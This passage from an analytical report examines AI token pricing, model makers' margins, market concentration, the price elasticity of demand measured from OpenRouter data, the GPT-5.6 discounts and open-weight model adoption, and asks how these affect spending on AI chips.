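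The efficiency case also depends on how much the saving lowers the price customers pay. With *p* = 4 and *c* = 1, halving the chip time saves only 0.5 per token. If the model maker passes on the full saving, the price falls to 3.5, and at an elasticity of 1.1 chip use for inference falls by 42 percent. The elasticity would have to be about 5.2 to prevent that fall. If the price had started at 1.25, the same halving would lower it to 0.75, and an elasticity of about 1.36 would be enough. Thin margins could therefore help chip makers indirectly, because each improvement in efficiency would lower the price by a larger percentage.

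When compute gets cheaper, model makers may not pass on any of the saving. In the supply chain that Qian and colleagues analyse, the lower cost encourages customers to do more fine-tuning, which improves their products and raises demand for inference. The model provider may respond by raising its inference price.

The token price is also only part of the cost of using AI. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, warns against treating Jevons's observation as a law, partly because other costs can matter more than inference. Suppose a task costs $5, with $1 for tokens and $4 for an employee to check the result. Halving the token price lowers the cost of the task by only 10 percent. Even if the elasticity of demand for the task is 2, token use rises by 23 percent. These other costs weaken the response to any price cut, but they are a bigger problem for chip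 demand when the cut comes from efficiency.

### What the calculation leaves out

New model makers can enter the market even as margins fall, and investors may pay for their training. In the large cut at *s* = 1 and an elasticity of 0.8, compute spending fell from 400 to 317, so entrants would have to spend 83 on training to make up the difference. Entry also changes how prices fall. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71 percent a year, mostly because new models offered better value. Sellers rarely changed the prices of existing models, and they raised the prices of heavily used ones as often as they cut them. A falling price for a given capability could therefore reflect thinner margins, more efficient models or both.

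Better models also raise the number of tokens people want at any given price, but the formula leaves out this effect of training on later demand. In the large cut at *s* = 1 and an elasticity of 1.1, compute spending rose from 400 to 449, while the part spent on training fell from 300 to 90. If that reduction in training lowered later demand by 11 percent, the gain in compute spending would disappear.

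The calculation holds chip prices fixed, although chip makers can change them and limited supply can push them up. Model makers' margins can also shrink because compute gets more expensive, as happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra reports that the company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. When margins shrink this way, more money goes to the owners of chips, but AI doesn't get cheaper for users.

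Compute spending also covers more than chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, with the rest going to things like buildings and power. The formula also applies only to companies that sell tokens, and others own much of the world's AI computing power. The part it covers is growing, however. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year.

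Applying the condition to the actual market requires estimates of model makers' margins, how much further competition could reduce them, and the reinvestment share. It also requires an estimate of the price elasticity of demand across the whole market, separate from the effects of better models and of customers switching between sellers. The reinvestment share is the hardest to measure, because company accounts record what labs spent on training but not what they would have spent with less profit.

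## How competitive the model market is and how thin its margins are

In the worked example with *n* rivals, every new model maker lowers the price of AI because they all sell the same product. In the actual market, a new model lowers its rivals' margins only if customers would accept it as a substitute. Many companies have entered since 2024, but few sell a model that customers treat as a substitute for the best closed models.

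### Entry

Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model creators on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 in early December. Inference providers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90, and models from 253 to 651 during 2025. These totals include companies that had left OpenRouter, so they measure entry rather than the number of current competitors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found 318 models on OpenRouter in late March 2026, but counted only current listings, so the lower number doesn't mean the market has shrunk.

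Nearly all the new creators released open-weight models. By December 2025 there were 75 creators of open-weight models and 10 of closed ones, and the number of closed-model creators hadn't changed since April. A new inference provider needs only chips and a downloaded open-weight model, not the training budget a new frontier lab needs, which is of the size that Poolside failed to raise.

The number of providers competing to run the same model also varies widely. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten providers each, but 137 had only one. Most closed models had a single seller, usually the company that made them. When several clouds sold the same closed model, they charged almost identical prices because their contracts with the model maker usually require it. Adding another seller of Claude, for example, therefore makes it easier to buy but doesn't lower its price.

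### Prices

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 85 to 91 percent, depending on which other model features they control for. Such a large gap would be hard to sustain if customers thought the two kinds of model were equally good. The index may miss differences in quality, and customers may also pay for a familiar brand, privacy or better support.

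Sellers of open-weight models also change their prices more often than sellers of closed ones. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9 percent for closed models. At those rates, the price of a typical token changes about every ten weeks for open-weight models and about every two years for closed ones.

Makers of closed models mostly change prices by releasing new versions. Nolan reports that price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, which Anthropic attributes to new model versions and contractual discounts. The list prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Nishball and colleagues, Sacra's *Anthropic* and Tunguz. Luna's earlier price is calculated from the size of the cut.

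| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 15 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 4 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 30, 2026 | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Before July 30, 2026 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | From July 30, 2026 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Anthropic has cut the price of Opus by almost three quarters since August 2025, but it has also added Fable, which costs two and a half times as much as the current Opus. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna is unusual because it applied to a model already on sale. PitchBook (2026) points out that a price cut reduces gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of it lowers the cost. If Luna's costs hadn't fallen, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin above 80 percent on it before the cut to avoid losing money on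 every token afterwards. Tunguz suggests that the cut reflects either a large cost saving or an attempt to win market share, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

The closest substitutes for the best models now cost much less than those models do. Tunguz groups Sol with the open-weight Kimi K3 and calculates that in early August they offered 96 percent of the measured ability of Opus 5 and Fable 5 at about 40 percent of the cost. If buyers also come to consider this middle group nearly as good, competition from it could reduce frontier margins more than many new small models would.

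Du dates the start of serious price competition to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at 14 cents. Du looked for the date that best divides 60 list prices into an earlier and a later pattern, and reports a p-value of 0.005 for May 2024. But that p-value overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if Du had chosen the date in advance instead of picking the best of many candidates. July 2024 fits almost as well, and only 16 of the prices come from before the May break.

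Even if prices did start to fall faster in May 2024, competition may not have been the cause. Du also estimates that productivity rose about fourfold during 2024, which could explain lower prices without any change in margins. But Du compares the quality of models with their prices rather than with what they cost to run, so the estimate can't show whether costs or margins fell.

According to Du, prices halve every 1.1 years among models that cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, but show almost no trend among those above $5. Competition may be stronger at the bottom of the market than at the top, but Du groups the models by price, which can hide price cuts at the top. If a flagship model's successor costs $4, the successor falls outside the top group, so that group's average price can't fall very far.

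### Concentration

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so five equal firms give 5 × 20², or 2,000. Du calculates that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent. The four largest companies still had 81 percent of the market.

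Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. That number rose from 2.2 in early 2023 to 4.8 in early 2026. In the worked example, perfect competition raises chip sales by 1/*n*, so the possible gain would have fallen from about 46 percent of sales to 21 percent over the same period.

The index depends heavily on what counts as the market. The estimate of 1,150 for frontier models, cited earlier, can't describe the same market as Du's, since a 34 percent share for OpenAI contributes 1,156 points by itself. On OpenRouter, Google and Anthropic together had more than half of all use until September 2025. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, using the 2,500 threshold for high concentration from older American merger guidelines. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, which Du's figure exceeds.

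A single index for all uses can also look competitive when there is little competition within each use. Suppose a different company has a monopoly in each of ten equally large uses of AI. The index for the whole market is 1,000, which looks competitive, but every customer faces a monopolist. Demirer and colleagues found some specialisation of this kind. No model led in all 12 of the uses they compared, which ranged from programming to translation, although Google's models led in just over half. Most businesses that used several models still sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model gained customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet, which suggests that those customers didn't see other companies' models as close substitutes.

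However, no lead lasted long. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of use there, and none of them had existed that February. Anthropic also has to keep replacing its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from models at most six months old. A lab like this can earn high margins for years, but only by releasing a better model every few months.

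### Gross margins at the labs

Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply a similar starting margin of 40 percent. The revenue and inference costs in Anthropic's prospectus imply a margin of 85 percent for the first half of 2026. Palazzolo uses the same figure in the headline *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

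A margin that rose from 38 percent to a little over 70 percent could hardly average 85 percent, so the two estimates probably include different costs. The 85 percent estimate leaves out direct costs other than computing, such as customer support. It also depends on how Anthropic divides its machines between research and customers. A stricter estimate, which treats all of Anthropic's computing as a cost of serving customers, gives a margin of 45 percent. The true gross margin should be well above that, since most of the computing went to research and training.

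OpenAI's 2025 figures in the previous section imply a gross margin of about 38 percent if the cost of sales includes all inference, or 65 percent if it includes only inference for paying users. Either method is defensible, since free users may become subscribers or see advertisements. Both margins are based on figures from before the price cut for Luna.

| Company | Period | Computing counted as a cost | Share of revenue left |
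|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | Inference | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Inference | 85% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | All | 45% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | All | 42% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Paying users' inference | 65% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | All inference | 38% |

Anthropic's margin rose even though it had cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025. Nishball and colleagues attribute the rise to lower costs. In their tests, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100, while the total cost per chip was only about 70 percent higher, so each token cost about a tenth as much. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet to Opus, which raised the average price per token. Because the price cut came from efficiency and Anthropic kept part of the saving, it is weak evidence of what would happen to chip demand if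 competition forced the company to accept a thinner margin.

Anthropic's margin after all computing costs fell from 52 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 42 percent in the third. Anthropic blamed most of the fall on short-term computing, which made up about half of the third quarter's computing bill. If short-term computing cost 50 percent more than computing under long contracts, the extra cost would explain nearly all of the fall. Adding back the $600 million lost to price cuts would raise the margin by only two points. Price competition had begun to affect Anthropic by then, but expensive computing reduced its margin more.

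Nishball and colleagues argued in May that competition wouldn't erode the labs' margins. They thought open-weight models were still noticeably worse at professional work, and that no lab had enough computing capacity to serve the whole market, so none could gain much by undercutting the others. Since then, OpenAI has cut Luna's price and Kimi K3 has narrowed the quality gap, which makes the first reason less convincing. The second still seems sound, but a shortage of computing capacity doesn't guarantee profits for model makers, because the owners of that capacity can raise their prices too, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

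### Gross margins on cheaper models

For Chinese model makers, margins have to be inferred from prices, which are a poor guide. DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at 55 cents per million input tokens in early 2025, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could have charged less, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek earned. DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which Du says cuts the computation per token 18-fold. A company with costs that low could charge very little and still have a comfortable margin.

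Companies that run open-weight models come closest to being identical rivals, since they can all download the same product. But Demirer and colleagues found that their prices for the same model varied widely, with a standard deviation as high as 1.7 times the average for some models. Faster providers tended to charge more, and about 14 percent of providers were more than five times as fast as the slowest one offering the same model. Demirer and colleagues still thought the price differences were surprisingly large. Some buyers may not compare prices, or may stay with a provider they trust.

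In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that margins were widening at Fireworks, Baseten and Fal, three companies that sell inference. Falling costs and rapidly growing demand can widen margins for a while even in a crowded market, because providers need time to add capacity. So although the market for running open-weight models is more competitive than the market for frontier models, its margins may not be as thin as the number of sellers suggests.

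Closed models have more room for price cuts than open-weight models. If Anthropic's gross margin really is 85 percent, competition could push its average price down by more than 80 percent before the company lost money on each token, even if chips and software didn't improve. Customers also spend far more on closed models, so even a modest fall in margins on closed models would save them more than removing all the profit from open-weight inference.

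### Rising margins and rising chip sales

Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, while Anthropic's gross margin rose sharply. So chip sales can boom when a leading model maker earns high margins. But this doesn't show that high margins caused the boom, or that chip sales wouldn't have grown faster with thinner ones.

Better models could have raised both margins and chip sales in 2026. In the example with a single model maker, a model worth 20 more per unit raises the price of AI from 80 to 90, the model maker's gross margin from 25 to 33 percent, and chip sales from 20 to 30. Under perfect competition, the same improvement would have raised chip sales to 60. The events of 2026 are therefore compatible with the view that thin margins increase chip sales.

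They are also compatible with the view that profits pay for chips, and Anthropic's quarterly accounts don't show which view is right. Its spending on computing rose by about $2.2 billion in the second quarter, when its margin after computing costs increased from 28 to 52 percent of revenue. Spending rose by another $4.3 billion in the third quarter, when the margin fell to 42 percent. Spending therefore grew both when the margin rose and when it fell. The larger increase in the third quarter doesn't show that low margins lead to more spending, because the influence ran mostly the other way, with expensive computing reducing the margin.

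A price change on an existing model is more informative because the model's quality stays the same. Luna's 80 percent price cut is the best example from 2026. In the week ending August 18, less than three weeks after the cut, Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra. Some of Luna's tokens would have gone to other models without the cut, so its ranking doesn't show how much total use increased.

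## How strongly buyers respond to token prices

Better AI models usually cost more, and many customers buy them anyway, so a simple comparison of prices and sales makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose halving the price of any model would double its use, an elasticity of 1. A weak model costs $1 per million tokens and sells 100 million tokens. A strong model would sell 500 million at that price, but it costs $5, so it also sells 100 million. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that price has no effect on sales.

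Following one model over time avoids this problem, but sellers rarely change their prices. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) found that changes in models' own prices accounted for only about 0.02 percent of price variation on OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026. Use can also grow because models improve. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a report on more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes how reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, led to new kinds of applications.

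An experiment would be the best way to measure how buyers respond to price. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) argues that a seller's past records are usually not enough, because the seller chose its prices and products with some idea of what customers would pay. The paper recommends offering randomly chosen prices within a safe range for a while, and comparing customers of the same type over the same period. So far, researchers studying the wider market have had to work with prices that sellers did not set at random.

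### Providers of the same model

Demirer and colleagues account for differences in quality by comparing providers that run the same open-weight model. If the cheaper providers sell more, a better model can't be the reason. The data consist of 32,539 observations from 2025, each showing how many tokens one provider sold of one model on one day. All the estimates control for the provider's speed, the delay before an answer starts, and the length of text it accepts.

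| What the calculation compares | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All open-weight models and providers on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Providers of the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Changes in a provider's price relative to others selling the same model that day | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The lowest estimate, 0.55, has the problem described above because it compares good models with bad ones. Adding a separate baseline for each model removes the effect of lasting quality differences, and the elasticity almost doubles.

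But cheap providers might also be better in ways missing from the data, such as reliability. The last estimate uses a separate baseline for each provider on each model and allows for daily changes in each model's popularity. It therefore reflects only whether a provider's sales rise when it becomes cheaper than usual compared with its rivals. The elasticity hardly changes, which suggests that hidden differences between providers didn't distort the 1.08 much. Given the standard error, the true figure could be between about 0.7 and 1.5.

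Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers' decisions. Customers can choose a provider themselves or let the software choose one, and the software takes price into account. When a provider cuts its price, the software may send it more requests even if no customer has noticed the cut. Speed is another complication, since a provider with many customers may slow down. Demirer and colleagues repeated the calculation without the measures of speed and other performance, and the results were very similar.

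*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a separate analysis of OpenRouter data by whoisnnamdi, also found an elasticity of almost exactly 1. Price explained only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's use over time.

### From one provider to the whole market

When one provider cuts its price, much of its extra business comes from other providers. But when all of them cut prices, total use rises only if customers do more with AI. The effect of thin margins on chip sales depends mainly on how much more customers do.

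Suppose ten equal providers each sell 100 million tokens a day. One of them cuts its price by 1 percent and, at an elasticity of 1.11, sells another 1.11 million tokens. If 80 percent of those tokens come from the other nine providers, total use rises by only 0.22 million. If all ten cut their prices by 1 percent, each gains 1.11 million tokens and loses 0.89 million to the others, so total use rises by 0.22 percent. In general, for equal providers, the market's elasticity is one provider's elasticity multiplied by the share of its extra sales that doesn't come from rivals.

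| Share of extra sales taken from rivals | Elasticity for the whole market |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Nobody has published a good measurement of this share, but it should be high for companies that sell the same model through the same marketplace. Demirer and colleagues reason the same way. They call their estimates preliminary and treat them as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox, because an estimate just above 1 for a single provider implies one well below 1 for the market.

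They allow that the effect could be larger over longer periods. A company may need months to decide whether to use AI and how much, so a price change that lasts a few weeks may not affect its plans, while several years of falling prices could. They note that the rapid growth in token use is consistent with this, though better models could also explain it.

### Competition between groups of models

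The comparison of providers covers only open-weight models, because closed models cost almost the same wherever customers buy them. To include closed models, Lisk groups 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheapest ones. A group's average price changes more than a single model's price, so changes over time account for about 23 percent of the price variation between these products, compared with 0.02 percent for individual models.

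A group's average price can fall without any seller changing a price. If a new customer makes heavy use of a company's cheapest flagship model, the average price of the company's flagships falls and their total use rises. The new customer caused both changes, but the rise in use looks like a response to a lower price. Lisk tries to remove such effects by using only the part of each price that is predictable from the number and quality of other products. This works if those other products affect a group's sales only through its price and its share of sales among open or closed models.

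Correcting for unmeasured quality lowers the average elasticity in Lisk's simpler model from 0.72 to 0.50. If unmeasured quality hides part of the response to price, the correction should raise the elasticity, as it did for Demirer and colleagues. Lisk's figure rises to 0.78 only after Lisk also allows for closer competition among open-weight models, and among closed models, than between the two groups.

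The 0.78 depends on an assumption about the size of the market. The method requires a number for all the tokens that customers might have bought on OpenRouter, including those they bought elsewhere or not at all. Nobody can observe that number, so Lisk sets it at twice the number of tokens that OpenRouter actually handled each week. Half of the potential market is then always outside OpenRouter. Other assumptions give different results:

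| Potential market, as a multiple of actual use | Share outside OpenRouter | Elasticity for one product |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 67% | No valid result |

The model is unstable at a multiple of 2.5, and at 3 it breaks down, implying that customers buy more when the price rises. Lisk therefore describes the level of price sensitivity as suggestive rather than definitive. That seems right, since lowering the multiple from 2 to 1.5 raises the elasticity from below 1 to above 1.

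The assumption that the potential market is always twice actual use is a more serious problem for the market as a whole. Weekly use in the study rose from 3.2 trillion tokens to 9.9 trillion, and the method treats all of this growth as an increase in potential sales, even if lower prices caused some of it. The model implies an elasticity of about 0.1 for OpenRouter as a whole, which is the price coefficient of 0.211 multiplied by the half of the potential market that is not actual use. But this figure comes from the model's assumptions about how buyers choose, not from the growth in total use.

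### How long customers take to switch

Zhang and colleagues have a longer series of OpenRouter data, from February 2024 to October 2026. They first tried to use DeepSeek's entry in January 2025 as a natural experiment, since its low prices made other models look expensive. This method gave an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. But they got about the same answer when they applied it to 26 eight-week periods, most of which had nothing to do with DeepSeek's entry. They concluded that the method was measuring the ordinary difference in sales between cheap and expensive models of similar ability. If the expensive models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, the true response is larger than 0.7.

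They also looked at price changes of 10 percent or more to closed models already on sale, but found only 23. The implied response was 0.06 after one week, 0.63 after eight weeks and 0.89 after twelve. These estimates are imprecise, and the models' shares of use were already moving in the same direction before the price changes, so some of the later movement might have happened anyway.

The delay is still informative because it fits other evidence on how quickly customers switch models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a price change takes about five and a half weeks, so a study of only the first week would have found almost no response. Customers have to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software before they can benefit from a lower price. Allowing for this delay, Zhang and colleagues put the full response at 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49.

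Even the full response applies only to a single model. Zhang and colleagues measure each model's share of use, and shares add up to 100 percent, so one model's share can rise only if other models' shares fall. If every model became cheaper by the same percentage and total use doubled, the shares might not change.

Model makers' own pricing suggests that customers may respond more strongly than these studies find. A company maximising its profit wouldn't charge a price at which its own elasticity is below 1, because raising the price would increase its revenue and leave it fewer tokens to serve. At the 73 percent gross margin that Zhang and colleagues use, the standard formula implies an elasticity of about 1.4 for a single model. Either the measured elasticities are too low, or model makers charge less than would maximise their current profit. Lisk suggests the second, since a lab may accept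 lower profits now to attract users, collect usage data, and get developers to build software around its models.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made much larger price cuts than those in the earlier studies. On July 9, it launched three versions of GPT-5.6: Luna (the cheapest), Terra (mid-range) and Sol (the most powerful). From July 27 to August 14, it offered Luna and Terra at half price through OpenRouter. On July 30, it also cut Luna's list price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). With both reductions, OpenRouter customers paid 90 percent less for Luna than at launch and 60 percent less for Terra. Sol's price did not change.

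OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (2026) compares average daily use during the 19 days of discounts with the 19 days before. The last two columns below are calculated as if customers paid the final discounted price throughout the discount period.

| Model | Final discount | Change in daily tokens | Change in spending | Implied response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6× | 2.2× | 1.9 |
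| Luna | 90% | 13.8× | 1.4× | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1× | 1.1× | not applicable |

For Luna, whose price fell to a tenth, the implied response is ln 13.8 / ln 10, or 1.1. The response is above 1 for both models, and customers spent more in total on both despite the discounts. Few other price changes in this market have raised use so clearly.

Use of Sol also jumped immediately when its 50 percent discount began on August 17. This makes it more likely that the earlier discounts caused most of the increase in the use of Terra and Luna.

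The exact numbers are less certain. For the first three days, the discount was only 50 percent. Using the average discount over the whole period raises the implied responses to about 2.0 for Terra and 1.3 for Luna. Terra and Luna were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and their use would have grown somewhat even without the discounts. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier model's share of use within an application typically peaks about four weeks after the application adopts it. For Terra and Luna's earliest customers, that peak would have come in the middle of the discount period.

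Sol launched on the same day, so the 11 percent rise in its use gives some idea of this normal growth. If use of Terra and Luna would also have grown by 11 percent without discounts, the responses fall slightly, to about 1.8 and 1.1 at the final prices. But some of Sol's customers may have switched to the discounted models, in which case its use would have grown faster without the discounts.

### Where the extra use came from

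OpenAI's Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors. OpenRouter presents this as a sign that the discounts mainly took share from other labs. But OpenAI's other models lost a much larger fraction of their earlier share, about 30 percent, compared with about 6 percent for competitors.

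Even if Luna had attracted only new use, total use would have grown and every other model's share would have fallen. Token use rose at most of the large model makers during the discounts, though not at Anthropic. The three-quarters figure therefore describes how the lost share was divided, and it can't be used in the calculation above as the share of extra sales taken from rivals.

Terra and Luna's combined use rose at most 13.8-fold, while their share of use on OpenRouter rose about 11-fold, so total use there rose by at most about a quarter, or a third allowing for rounding. Paid use on OpenRouter grew by an average of about 26 percent every 19 days between early January and mid-November 2026, so total use probably didn't grow much faster than usual during the discounts. This could be true even if much of the discounted models' use was new, because their extra tokens equalled at most about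 a tenth of all the tokens OpenRouter had handled before.

### What happened when the discounts ended

More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discounts. In the six days afterwards, about 32 percent of them used the models again, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. Some of the others may not have needed a model in so short a period. Those who stayed still paid less than the original prices, because OpenAI's own price cuts remained in place. Luna, for example, cost 80 percent less than at launch.

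Average daily use of the two models was 38 percent higher after the discounts than during them, although most customers had stopped using them. OpenRouter said in an August 28 post that this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. The price of both models had just doubled, so the calculation that gave 1.9 and 1.1 would give about −0.5 here, as though customers bought more because the price went up. More likely, a few large customers had finished testing the models and started using them in earnest. The discounts or OpenAI's permanent price cuts may have led to this after a delay, but it could also have happened without either.

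The response to a temporary discount can also overstate the response to a lasting price cut. A customer with a million documents to classify may do the work while the model is cheap and then stop, so part of the extra use is work that would otherwise have been done later. But some customers who won't rebuild their software for a 19-day discount would do so for a permanent one. It is hard to tell which effect was larger without a longer record.

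### A plausible range for the whole market

Over the first few months after a price cut, the elasticity for the whole market is probably between about 0.2 and 0.8. The elasticity for a single provider is 1.11, so the market figure would be about 0.2 if 80 percent of a provider's extra sales came from rivals, and about 0.8 if 30 percent did. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because providers of the same model are such close substitutes. No study has measured the elasticity for the whole market directly, so this range is a judgement.

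The evidence that the short-run figure is below 1 is fairly good, but it is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because they all use data from OpenRouter, where customers can switch models more easily than most. Zhang and colleagues point out that these data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the labs' own consumer products. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee don't see token prices, so they can respond to a price cut only if the lab lowers the fee or allows more use. The short-run response of the whole market could therefore be weaker than that of OpenRouter's customers.

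Over a year or more, a price elasticity of about 0.7 to 1.5 seems reasonable, though much less evidence supports it. Companies can redesign their work in that time, and developers can build products that were uneconomical at the old price. Coding agents on OpenRouter went from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October as the price of a given level of capability fell, but models also got better at long tasks, which may explain some of the increase. When Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on tokens per request, they found a small response of about 0.1 with some methods and a response in the wrong direction with another.

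The growth in token use on Ramp can't narrow this range much, because it could reflect either a strong response to price or a weak one combined with a lot of added use from better models and new customers.

Based on Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, a small price cut would raise its total compute spending only if the elasticity of demand is above 0.86. That threshold is slightly above the short-run range but well within the long-run range. A general fall in margins could therefore reduce compute spending for some months, until extra use made up for lower spending on training, if it ever did.

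## Whether open-weight models bring new use or only move it

The company that trains an open-weight model usually earns nothing when others run it, though inference providers may still add a margin. If thin model margins bring a lot of new AI use, open-weight models should therefore bring new use too.

Some open-weight tokens come from people and businesses that didn't use AI before. Others come from existing customers who take on tasks that cost too much at closed-model prices, and the rest come from tasks that closed models used to do. New users and new tasks add to chip demand. A task that moves from a closed model only replaces one use of chips with another, and the closed model's maker loses the gross profit it earned on that task.

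Suppose, as before, that a closed model's token sells for 4 and needs chip time worth 1, and that its maker spends half of its gross profit on training. If a customer moves to an open-weight model that costs 1 per token and needs the same chip time, spending on inference stays the same, but spending on training falls by 1.5 for each token moved. Offsetting that loss takes one and a half new tokens, so open-weight models raise total compute spending only if more than 60 percent of their tokens are new. If the closed model's maker spent all of its gross profit on training, the threshold would be 75 percent. Companies that train open-weight models also buy chips, so the real threshold is somewhat lower.

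### Shares of tokens, spending and firms

Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter on average, at about six times the price of open-weight ones. Closed models therefore received more than 95 percent of the spending. Demirer and colleagues, who followed the same marketplace through 2025, found that the open-weight share rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek released better models, then fell back to 25 percent by December. They attribute the fall to closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app. Open-weight models can therefore lose customers to cheaper closed ones.

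The share rose much further in 2026. Tunguz puts it at 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. At Vercel, it first passed 70 percent in the autumn, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). But Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which draws on a survey of about 400 decision-makers at American companies, puts open-weight models at only 19 percent of tokens and 4 percent of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, though its figures also show that open-weight models' share of use is growing.

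The table adds figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), which reports on the data company Databricks. The earlier share of spending in Menlo's data comes from 岳's Chinese-language article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

| Customers | Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
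|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% | not available |
| OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% | not available |
| OpenRouter | Tunguz | Summer 2026 | 69% | not available |
| Vercel | Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | Vaughan-Nichols | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks | Le Monde Informatique | July 2026 | 7.3% | not available |
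| Databricks | Le Monde Informatique | Early November 2026 | 30.9% | not available |
| American companies | 岳 | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| American companies | Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Much of the difference comes from who the customers are. Developers on OpenRouter and Vercel can switch models easily, while many large companies buy directly from a lab or a cloud company. The sources also count different things. Vercel's June figure is too low because it counts only four labs that serve their own open-weight models, and Databricks leaves out tokens that its customers send to models hosted elsewhere. Giveaways also distort the totals. Dataconomy reports that free promotions in coding tools raised the token count of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model.

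The share of firms using open-weight models is lower still. In August 2026, 6.4 percent of the businesses on Ramp that paid for AI used open-weight models, or 3.6 percent of all businesses on Ramp. In January, the share among AI buyers was 4.5 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Ramp considers its own figure too high because it counts any business that pays a platform offering many models, including closed ones. But this method also misses companies that run open-weight models on their own machines or through a large cloud company. A small number of heavy users can produce a large share of tokens, so Ramp's 6.4 percent and OpenRouter's 69 percent don't contradict each other.

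None of these sources covers the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-weight adoption "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks, an inference provider, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 280 trillion a week, while Menlo's figures imply about 164 trillion a week for all of OpenRouter. Enterprise shares are probably the better guide to the spending that pays for chips, while OpenRouter's shares are probably more useful for seeing what buyers do when switching is easy.

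### How much of the growth is new

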